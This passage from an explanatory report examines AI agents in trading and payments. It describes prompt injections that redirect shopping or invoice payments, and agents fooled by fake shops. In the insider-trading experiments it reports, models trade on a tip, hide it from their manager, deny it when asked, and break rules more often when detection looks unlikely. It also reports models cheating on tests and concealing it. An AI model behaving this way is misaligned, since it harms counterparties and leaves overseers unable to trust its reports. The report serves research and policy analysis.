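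The simulation shows that a crash is possible under those conditions, but it does not estimate how likely one is. Its agents all received the same headline and sold everything at once, whereas customers' agents would have different holdings, instructions and news sources. People also fall for false news, as human investors did with the Emulex release long before language models existed, so agents should be compared with the people they replace.

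### Whether better decisions would help

An agent that sells on a fake headline has made a mistake, and a better agent would check the story first. If most agents checked headlines before selling, a hoax would cause few sales and bystanders would be safer.

True news is a harder problem, because every agent may be right to sell. In another version of the 100-agent example, real bad news reduces the value of the share by 2%. The agents have all borrowed against their shares, and their lenders will seize and sell the shares if the price drops by 5%. Buyers haven't yet reacted to the news and will still buy the first $20 million of shares at the old price. The table shows what one agent loses, depending on what the other 99 do.

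| | The others hold | The others sell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds | 2% | about 8% |
| The agent sells | nothing | 3.2% on average |

If the other agents hold, an agent that sells avoids the 2% loss. If the others sell, the price falls by about 8%, and an agent that held would have its shares sold near the bottom. Selling is better in both cases, so a perfect decision-maker would sell. But when all 100 agents sell, they lose a total of $3.2 million, compared with $2 million if all had held.

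The extra $1.2 million goes to the agents' buyers as a group. Those who bought early paid too much, but those who bought near the bottom gained more than the early buyers lost. A pensioner who has to sell at the bottom loses 8% without having traded with any of the agents, and a risk assessment that covered only the people who bought from the agents would miss that loss.

In this example, agents that have borrowed can't wait out the crash. An agent that hadn't borrowed could wait for the price to settle, lose 2%, and perhaps buy more shares at the bottom, which would make the crash less severe for everyone else. So better decisions can help if principals allow their agents to wait. A tight loss limit in the mandate would have much the same effect as the lender's rule, because it would force the agent to sell at the worst time.

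Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which traders run by language models read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models acted more alike. If the same is true in real markets, better models would make individual errors rarer but the remaining shared errors more dangerous.

### Reasons for doubt

In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, only 2% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports. Another 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 80% used agents to support decisions under human control. The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. A year earlier, Hall had told members of Parliament that the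 Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Retail agents are also small compared with the market. To match the $4.1 billion sale of 2010, each of the 150,000 agent accounts that Robinhood reported by September 2026 would have to sell about $27,000 of shares at the same moment. Many owners must also approve each trade, which would spread the orders out. This is reassuring for the market as a whole, but less so for a thinly traded company, where a few million dollars of sales could move the price a lot.

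Traders also moved together long before they used AI agents. The Bank of England describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. When some of them cut their positions in 2026, they contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, though little of the stress spread to other markets. An agent may add no new risk if it replaces a trader who already acted like the others.

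Agents might even reduce herding if they tailored their strategies to each customer, a possibility that PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* attributes to the Bank. A retired customer and a 25-year-old have different reasons to sell. Models from different companies may also trade differently. In the simulated crash, the extra selling came from agents whose model sold when prices fell, so mixing in models that hold or buy would presumably have reduced the drop.

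However, the evidence that models differ enough is not strong. Wang and Saxena tested three models from three companies, and all three sold everything on the fake headline. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of a prediction market, where people bet on future events. In that study, ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Buying agents from ten companies may therefore protect much less than the ten unrelated models in the earlier table would.

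### Testing and stopping agents together

A firm can test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about what happens when thousands of agents react to the same news. Hall has proposed training and testing trading systems in simulated markets with many agents, and the Bank of England is now running such simulations. Project Logos, its joint project with the Bank for International Settlements, studies AI agents acting as portfolio managers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said its tests would focus on herding.

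The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said in June that agents might need new regulation because they could amplify volatility by reacting in unison, according to Constantin's (2026) *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The Bank is studying possible safeguards with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. These include circuit breakers and kill switches that would restrict or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

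A kill switch that stops every trading agent at once is itself a trigger they all react to together. It stops agents that would have bought as well as those that are selling, so a person who needs cash that afternoon may find no buyer at any price. A switch that blocked only sales by agents would still let them buy, but it would also prevent the agents' principals from selling a falling share through them while everyone else could sell. If agents could anticipate the switch, they would have a reason to sell before it came on.

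## Shopping and payment agents tricked into paying fraudsters

A fraudster can now take a shopper's money by fooling the shopper's agent, without contacting the shopper. The shopper loses first, but the honest shop also misses a sale, and a bank may have to refund its customer. Better judgement by the agent would protect all three, whereas in the office market a better agent often gained at the other side's expense.

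In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI in December 2026, Arzu Abbasova describes an early warning. The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January, and its website closed after the retailer Next bought the brand. Fraudsters set up copycat sites to catch customers still looking for it. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT sometimes listed the fake sites when shoppers asked it for help. ChatGPT only recommended the fake shops, but an agent with a payment card could have bought from one.

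### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a certain pair of boots for up to $500. The mandate may name the shops the agent can use or leave the choice open. Allowing "any reputable shop" is convenient, but the agent must then decide which shops are reputable, and a fraudster will try to influence that decision.

The agent then searches for sellers. The results may include a copycat site alongside real ones, and it will match the request well because the fraudster designed it to. The seller's page may contain fake reviews and awards, which mislead people too. It may also contain a prompt injection, which a human visitor might never notice.

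Once the agent has picked a shop, it needs a payment credential, such as a card number or a token that stands in for one. A fake shop that receives the full card number can charge it again later. A token that works for only one shop and one amount limits the loss to that purchase.

A fraudster can also interfere with the payment itself, without setting up a shop. Abbasova imagines a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. An invoice arrives with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything. Ordinary persuasion can also work. In the vending test, Opus 4.8 paid a fraudulent wholesaler more than $9,000 for a "membership".

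The dispute starts when the customer notices the payment. The customer may deny agreeing to pay the shop, and the bank may reply that the agent had permission. Settling the dispute requires establishing what the customer allowed and what the agent did.

### What a signed mandate adds

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for recording that permission. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that a new version lets agents buy while the customer is away. The FIDO Alliance is developing shared standards from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard contributed (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

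For an unattended purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts a checkout mandate, which covers what it may buy and from which shops, and a payment mandate, which covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. The customer reads both on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, and signs them digitally.

The agent then fills a cart. The shop signs a record of the cart's contents and price, and the agent signs a final version of each mandate for that cart. Both final versions include a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's record, so any later change to the cart would show. The company that supplies the card credential checks the payment against the customer's limits before releasing a token. The shop checks the cart, and its payment processor takes the money.

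AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample mandate for one model of sneaker from one named shop, for up to $200, that expires after an hour. Limits like these hold even if a fraudster completely fools the agent. Ordinary code checks the numbers and names against the mandate, so hidden text can't make it release $900 or pay a shop the mandate doesn't name. The protocol's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

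A signed mandate is much weaker evidence that the shop is genuine. The agent drafts the list of permitted shops, so it could mistake a copycat for the real site and include it, and the customer might sign without noticing. The shop's signature confirms that this shop offered these boots at this price, but a fake shop can sign an offer too. The fake shop would also be responsible for checking the cart. The mandate also doesn't record why the agent chose one permitted shop over another, so a prompt injection that steers the agent within its limits leaves a valid record.

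Tighter limits leave less room for fraud, but a customer who has already chosen the shop and the product has done much of the agent's work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, which covers payments between agents, argues for expanding what people can safely delegate instead of maximising autonomy. AP2 offers one compromise by letting a shop ask the customer to confirm when it is unsure what they want, but a fraudster has no reason to ask.

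AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss or how to resolve disputes. Its mandates supply evidence that payment networks can use when they set liability rules. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2, so presumably many agents were making payments without its protection.

### False claims in Microsoft's simulated market

The best evidence that better agents are harder to trick comes from an experiment by Microsoft and Arizona State University. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors, and other agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase missing even one of these was worth nothing.

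To test manipulation, the researchers put fake awards, fake reviews and false, alarming claims about rivals in some businesses' descriptions. They also tested a basic and a more aggressive prompt injection. A control condition used honest descriptions.

| Customer's model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the aggressive prompt injection |
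| GPT-4o | Prompt injection redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Prompt injection redirected all payments; fake awards and reviews also worked |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection redirected all payments; fake awards and reviews also worked |

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the paper, reports that all payments went to the manipulative business, so honest restaurants earned nothing from those customers. The aggressive injection also contained made-up scandals about competitors, so a restaurant could lose sales because of a lie it never saw and could not answer.

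GPT-4.1 resisted manipulation far better than GPT-4o, an older model also made by OpenAI. This doesn't show that general ability made the difference, since developers also train models specifically to ignore planted instructions. Qwen3-14B rarely paid manipulative businesses, but only because it was so bad at shopping that it rarely paid anyone. Fraudsters can profit only from agents that can complete a purchase, so some improvements in ability increase the risk.

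When several businesses made offers, every model, even the resistant ones, strongly favoured the first to arrive. Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer 93.3% of the time in one set of runs. A fraudster could exploit this without any hidden text, since a fake shop that answers within a second might beat a real one that takes a minute. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred also cut the value customers received, by 65.4% with Sonnet 4 but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, the model that was vulnerable to prompt injection.

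The experiment measured which business got the money, not whether the food arrived. It also had no human shoppers to compare with the agents.

### Later tests of the same weakness

The models in that experiment are now several generations old. Later studies use different markets and can test the general pattern, but they don't replicate the original figures.

In Microsoft's follow-up study, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a buyer's agent bargain one-on-one with a seller's agent for coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. They used Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange pretexts for a low price, most of which a person would dismiss. Without the pretexts, GPT-5 never agreed to a losing deal in 1,000 rounds against itself. With them, the seller's agent sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5%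 for GPT-5 and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B.

The stronger models again did better, but a fraudster can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently at those rates, a fraudster has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 4 attempts on Qwen3-4B and in 139 on GPT-5. With automated messages, 139 attempts take little effort. A fraudster who knew which pretexts worked best would need fewer, and a pretext that works on one customer's agent may work on every agent that uses the same model. Huang and colleagues also report that in a network of more than a hundred agents, a single malicious message kept spreading for over twelve minutes, and that even GPT-5 struggled there.

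*From Chats to Markets* (2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of negotiation tests, and reports that current models resisted obvious attempts to exploit contracts. The paper recommends further work on prompt injection and on attackers who adapt to the agent's defences. This work matters because resisting a fixed list of tricks can make an agent seem safer than it is once fraudsters invent new ones.

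*BazaarBench* (2026) sets up a second-hand market where sellers may be fraudsters. In one condition, 20 of the 100 agents are told to get money through tactics such as listing goods they don't own and exaggerating the condition of items. The researchers start each comparison from the same saved market on day 30 to isolate the effect of those instructions. In a separate condition, the platform checks sellers' inventories and blocks listings that don't match. This kind of check could protect buyers whatever model their agents use.

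### The six banks' warning

In September 2026, six major banks published principles for shopping by AI agents. *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, calls them "trust principles". The banks warned that agents with permission to spend customers' money give fraudsters a new line of attack. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that they also feared that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that this kind of shopping could outpace consumer protections and industry standards. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that they were also concerned about privacy.

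The banks have an interest in saying so, because they often pay the refunds, but their existing defences are poorly suited to agents. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. A bank might treat an unfamiliar device or a purchase at 4 a.m. as a sign of theft, but an agent that is working properly can produce both.

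The American Banker opinion piece *Banks need to be at the table* argues that identity should come first because everything else depends on it. Knowing which agent is paying would help a bank stop impostors, but a customer's own agent could still pay a fake shop.

People are also easy to fool. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation* cites figures from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, on scams in which victims send the money themselves. Purchase scams made up 71% of those cases in 2024, and 85% of purchase scams began online. An agent that recognised half the fake shops its user would have trusted would reduce fraud even if it fell for the rest.

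### Who authorised the $500?

If a fake shop takes an American or British customer's money and never sends the goods, whether the customer gets the money back can depend on who authorised the payment.

British customers who pay by bank transfer can get a refund under two sets of rules. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, though the customer may have to cover up to £35. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the customer into making a transfer. These newer rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses. The bank may hold back up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

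A British customer who looks at the fake shop and approves the transfer can therefore expect at least £300 back, unless the bank shows gross negligence. A customer who left the decision to an agent may get nothing. If the customer claims that the payment was unauthorised, the bank can argue that the customer consented in advance, which the regulations allow. If the customer instead claims reimbursement as a scam victim, the rules require the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in this case the fraudster deceived software. Abbasova argues that such a payment may therefore qualify for a refund under neither route.

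The answer also depends on what the customer consented to. In Abbasova's invoice case, the payment was arguably unauthorised if the owner had only given permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts, rather than whatever account an invoice names. A signed mandate could settle the point. It would give the customer proof if the payment broke a limit, but it would give the bank evidence of the customer's consent if the payment stayed within the limits.

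American law gives less protection to customers who approve the payment themselves. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers unauthorised transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer who is tricked into sending $500 to a fraudster has still authorised the transfer, so the regulation gives no right to a refund. If a thief took the money with a stolen debit card instead, the customer would lose at most $50, provided they reported the theft within two business days of discovering it.

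Under Regulation E's official commentary, a customer who lends a card to someone, such as a relative, is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A bank could apply that rule to an agent, which would make the customer liable even for a payment outside the mandate. The customer could answer that the rule is about people and organisations, and that the fraudster who planted the text really initiated the transfer. The regulation doesn't settle which argument is right. It also doesn't cover business accounts, so an American owner in the invoice case couldn't use it.

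| How the fraudster got the money | British bank transfer of £400 | American transfer of $500 from a consumer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the customer's login | Refund, less up to £35 | Refund, less up to $50 if the customer reports quickly |
| Deceived the customer, who approved the payment | Refund, less up to £100 | No right to a refund |
| Deceived an agent acting within its mandate | Unclear | Probably no right to a refund |
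| Made an agent pay outside its mandate | Good argument for a refund | Unclear |

A customer who paid by credit card can sometimes recover the money without arguing about whether they authorised the payment. American customers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for most purchases between £100 and £30,000. Customers can lose that protection if an intermediary comes between the card company and the seller, which might happen if the agent's provider took the payment and bought the boots itself.

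### What shops and banks can claim

An honest shop can also lose money when an agent buys the wrong boots or the customer regrets the purchase. If the customer tells the card company that the agent had no permission, the shop may have to return the $500 after shipping the goods. PayPal promotes mandates to shops as evidence for such disputes, and to card issuers as a way to see that an agent made the purchase and whether the customer was present. A shop that keeps the mandate and its own signed record of the cart can show that it delivered what the customer allowed.

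When a fraudster copies a retailer's name, the retailer loses a sale and perhaps a customer's trust, but it isn't a party to the payment and gets no share of any refund.

Banks complain that they must judge whether a shopper authorised a purchase when they may see only what the agent spent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November discussion of how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank that refunds every disputed purchase also pays for mistakes by software it neither built nor chose.

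Customers could reply that they can't inspect the software either. The loss could instead fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A receiving bank can spot an account that collects money from many strangers, and the British rule that charges it half the refund gives it a reason to look. The developer may be better placed to stop prompt injection, given how much the choice of model mattered in Microsoft's market. Yet neither the British nor the American rules automatically make the developer pay.

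Company policies may change who bears the loss before the law does. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer", Abbasova reports. By contrast, American Express in April became the first card network to offer protection for agent purchases, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

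UK Finance (2025) called Britain's existing technology-neutral rules a strong foundation for agents. However, it is unclear whether software can be the victim of deception, which suggests that the rules need at least some clarification. The Financial Conduct Authority has since announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Payments Association expects the regulator's policy statements in 2027 or 2028, so customers may have to argue over the current wording until then.

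### Payments that nobody can reverse

All these refunds depend on a bank or card company that can return the money. Most cryptocurrency transfers don't involve such a company, and once the network confirms a payment, the sender can't cancel it. An exchange may freeze stolen funds that pass through it, but a quick thief can move them elsewhere first.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a fraudster fools an agent on one $500 purchase in 200. The average loss before refunds is $2.50 per purchase. If card customers recover 80% of their losses and cryptocurrency users recover 5%, the average final loss is 50 cents with a card and about $2.38 with cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency loss would fall to 50 cents only if the agent were fooled on about one purchase in 950. Someone might therefore trust the same agent with a card but not with a cryptocurrency wallet.

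Irreversible payments help honest sellers, because a customer can't receive the goods and then take back the money. They also move the risk of a bad deal from the seller to the buyer. Escrow can split that risk between them. Mao and colleagues describe a system on the Virtuals platform in which another AI agent evaluates the work before the seller gets paid. A fraudster could then try to fool the evaluator instead.

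In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by misleading the people who approved its payments. They altered the software that displayed transfers for approval, so that what looked like a routine transfer gave them control of a wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit couldn't reverse the theft and had to replace the missing coins, partly with loans. No AI agent was involved, but one that relied on the same display could have approved the same transfer.

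## A trading agent given an inside tip

In a 2023 experiment, an AI agent made an illegal trade and then deceived its own manager about it. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their figures don't describe current models. Other researchers have since used the same set-up to test newer models.

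### The 2023 experiment

GPT-4 played Alpha, a trading system that managed shares for a fictional firm. It could look up market data, trade and message colleagues, and had to explain each trade to a manager called Amy. It also wrote private reasoning that Amy would not see.

The researchers put Alpha under pressure in three ways. Amy wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, its search for safer trades failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another colleague, Sally, then told it that two companies were about to announce a merger. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), Alpha also learned that management would be unhappy about insider trading "if this gets discovered". That wording makes discovery sound like the problem, which may have encouraged secrecy.

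The researchers wrote most of these events into the prompt and sampled 300 continuations. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article about the experiment.

| Version of the test | Runs in which GPT-4 traded on the tip | Trades for which it hid the tip from Amy |
|---|---|---|
| Full pressure | about 75% | about 78% |
| Full pressure, with instructions against illegal trades | about 8% | about 95% |
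| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% |
| No pressure | none | – |

When the researchers asked GPT-4 after a deceptive report whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. Under full pressure, roughly half of all runs therefore ended with an illegal trade, a false explanation and a false denial. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reports that no version of the test brought the rate to zero, which conflicts with the last row.

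Telling GPT-4 not to trade illegally reduced hidden trades from about 58% of runs to about 8%. But Amy would have learned the truth about only one in twenty of the illegal trades it still made, compared with about one in five before.

### Newer models

In October 2026, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reran the test on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families in *When Agents Collude*. They varied the pressure and the instructions, which ranged from a demand for lawful conduct to permission to deceive. On average, a single agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and hid the reason after 90.8% of those trades. It nearly always continued to hide the reason when the manager asked directly.

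Teams of three agents traded on the tip much more often than single agents did. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the last decided, and these teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs. The gap was widest when the agents were told to act lawfully and refuse inside information, but also faced a threat that the firm would close and might delete them. Under those conditions, a single agent traded on the tip in 10% of runs and a team in 91%. A firm that tested its instructions on only one agent could therefore badly underestimate how often a team would trade on inside information.

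In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts based on the original experiment. The model mostly refused, and traded in a minority of cases. Their "refusal" category included every response that neither made nor identified the trade, so some confused responses may have been counted as refusals.

Neither study gave the tip to a leading closed model. The nearest evidence is from *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether current models follow trading rules, such as a ban on selling shares on the day of purchase. About 8% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra broke a rule, as did about 12% of those from Claude Fable and Kimi K3. The simulator blocked these orders. Astra's rate was lower partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions. Some violations may have been unintentional, because the prompts left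 out details that the agents needed. The agents had no inside information, so the results don't show whether they would trade on a tip.

### Who loses

Suppose Alpha buys 1,000 shares at $50 from a stranger, and an hour later a bidder offers $60 for every share in the company. The stranger has $50,000 instead of $60,000.

Whether Alpha caused the $10,000 loss depends on what it would otherwise have done. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) explains that American law traditionally requires insiders to disclose what they know or abstain from trading, and these two options give different answers. If Alpha had disclosed the merger, the stranger would have asked for about $60, so the loss is $10,000. If Alpha had abstained, a stranger who needed cash might have sold to someone else at $50 and been no better off. That buyer would then have made the $10,000, so the buyer is the one who loses from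 Alpha's trade. Either way, Alpha's profit comes from someone who didn't know about the merger. If the seller is a dealer, adverse selection spreads the cost to its other customers.

The companies whose secret Alpha used can lose money too. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer traded on a client's planned takeover, although he wasn't working on the deal. The Supreme Court accepted that a trader who misuses confidential information commits fraud by breaching a duty to its source. The source's loss can be much larger than the trader's profit. If heavy buying pushes up the share price before the announcement, and the bidder has to offer $61 instead of $60 for 20 million shares, the bidder pays an extra $20 million. A purchase of 1,000 shares wouldn't normally have that effect, but purchases by an agent trading for a large fund might.

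Amy is an informational counterparty because she relies on what the agent says. An honest report would have let her freeze the position and call the firm's lawyers. After a false report, she may repeat the agent's explanation to a regulator or give the agent more money because the trade looked skilful. The false report is also harder for her to detect than it was for the researchers, who knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip.

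An AI reviewer may fail to catch rule-breaking orders. Luo and colleagues asked models to check another model's orders, and Claude Fable accepted more of the rule-breaking ones when it could read the trading model's reasons. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this error. In one recorded case, an older DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, well past a 10% limit, and then tried to sell at that price while stating that the order complied with every rule.

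### Would a more capable agent behave better?

According to Manabat, when GPT-4 traded on the tip, it had usually recognised in its reasoning that the trade was illegal, but this didn't stop it. A better agent might recognise illegal trades more reliably and still make them.

Onyame and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, which gives some indication of how model size affects the results. These figures are for single agents.

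| Family | Traded on the tip: smaller model | Traded on the tip: larger model | Hid it after trading: smaller model | Hid it after trading: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.2% | 40.0% | 73.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 48.3% | 59.7% | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama versions) | 25.9% | 14.7% | 89.6% | 77.8% |

In two model families, the larger model traded and hid the tip more often, and in the third it did both less often. Llama 3.3, a later model the same size as the larger Llama 3.1, traded in only 27.2% of runs. Training made a clearer difference than size. The researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and then used a small honest model to guide each model's answers. The share of runs in which a single agent traded, hid the tip and kept lying fell from 31% to 6%, with little loss of ability on standard tests.

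The agents also responded to the risk of getting caught. Single agents traded in 45.4% of runs when they learned that detection was unlikely, and in 22.1% when they learned that regulators were watching closely. If agents weigh this risk, getting better at judging it could make them more law-abiding when surveillance is good and less so when it is poor.

A purchasing experiment found something similar. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told twelve models that a regulation required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement, but complied 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule would then save money on average, so it was the better decision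 for an agent judged only by its employer's costs. Across all conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and standard benchmarks didn't predict which would comply.

Those agents rarely hid what they were doing, since their reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of violations. Models were less open in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute caught every model it checked trying to cheat in cybersecurity tests, including GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

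The evidence therefore supports the claim that more capable agents recognize the law better, but not that recognizing it makes them refrain from breaking it. It also doesn't establish that more capable agents leave less trace in the market. The insider trading tests measured only what agents said about a trade, and the order remained in the records. A skilled agent could leave less trace by splitting its purchases into small orders, or by buying shares in a similar company whose price would rise on the same news, but the tests gave agents no opportunity to try.

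### Why the law asks about state of mind

Suppose a second agent buys 1,000 of the same shares at $50 on the same morning because the company's accounts look good. The person who sells to it also misses out on $10,000, but nobody has done anything wrong. The two purchases differ in the information the buyer had and its reason for buying.

*When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) lists the elements of insider trading under American law. Someone must buy or sell on the basis of important information that isn't public, in breach of a duty of trust, and with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or manipulate. Fraud law generally has a similar intent requirement, which protects people who make a false statement by mistake.

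Courts disagree about what it means to trade "on the basis of" inside information. Some require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only proof that the trader knowingly had it. Business Law Today's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* describes a compromise in which a court infers use from possession unless the trader can show otherwise.

It may be easier to prove that an agent used a tip than that a person did. An investigator could run the agent many times with and without Sally's message and compare how often it buys. This requires the same version of the model and a complete record of what the agent had read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a firm checked may not be the one running.

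Such a comparison would show that the tip caused the trade, but not that anyone intended fraud. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that scienter is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. A company can be responsible for what its employees know, but software isn't an employee. Better Markets, an American advocacy group, cites the law professor Deborah DeMott's view that an AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense.

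In its private reasoning, GPT-4 sometimes wrote that it must avoid mentioning the tip to Amy. This suggests intent, but a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its action. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also objects that the researchers supplied the role and the goal, so the model may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader.

Shkolnikov tested part of this on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The models' answers therefore depended partly on whether a lie could mislead her, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by intent to deceive. But the effect nearly vanished for Qwen when the question was worded negatively, and Shkolnikov argues that even a clear effect wouldn't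 show that the deceptive goal was the model's own. If a court had to settle that question before compensating a seller, the seller might never be compensated.

### Liability without a guilty machine

One substitute is to look for guilty knowledge among the people who deployed the agent. Michael and colleagues found no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model. They expect regulators to ask who approved the agent's data and whether those people knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it could trade on secrets. This works well against a manager who feeds deal documents to a trading agent, but it is harder to apply in the 2023 scenario. Sally knowingly passed the secret to a trading agent, but she warned that management disapproved of insider trading. Amy wanted profits but didn't know the secret. An employee's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the firm's, so the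 firm might escape liability if Sally's didn't.

A duty to supervise avoids that problem. American brokers and investment advisers must already have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information, and can break this rule even if nobody trades. The European Union's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they buy from others. A firm could keep deal documents away from its trading agents and block orders for any company on a restricted list.

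However, an agent can trade on a tip even when its firm supervises it reasonably. Michael and colleagues stress that the American standard does not require perfection and depends partly on industry practice, which is still forming for AI. If every firm adopts the same weak controls, those controls may count as reasonable while sellers keep losing money. Human review adds little protection when, as Better Markets points out, an agent can act faster than a person can read.

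Strict liability would make the deployer pay whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the harm. Better Markets predicts that courts will probably settle on a similar rule. The seller in the example would then need to prove only that the agent had used the tip, and a firm that couldn't control its agent would have a strong reason not to give the agent secrets.

Strict liability makes a case easier to win, but somebody must still notice the trade. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding humans liable won't be enough, because capable agents will sometimes cause harm without asking or telling anyone. American courts can make an insider trader give up the profit and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount. A trader who made $10,000 could therefore lose up to $40,000, so illegal trading is still profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below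 25%.

Liability could also fall on someone who could do little to prevent the trade. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes Robinhood's position that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do. A customer whose agent found a leaked merger document overnight and traded on it could then owe $10,000, plus a penalty, for a trade they didn't learn about until the next morning.

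## Agents that log in to other companies' sites and bank accounts

To shop from a customer's Amazon account or check a bank balance, an agent has to open pages that the public can't see. The customer has usually agreed to this, but the shop or bank may not have. The shop and the bank are informational counterparties because the agent uses data they hold. The pages may also contain details about other people who have never heard of the agent. The leading American case on whether an agent may access such pages is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop for its users.

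### How Comet shops on Amazon

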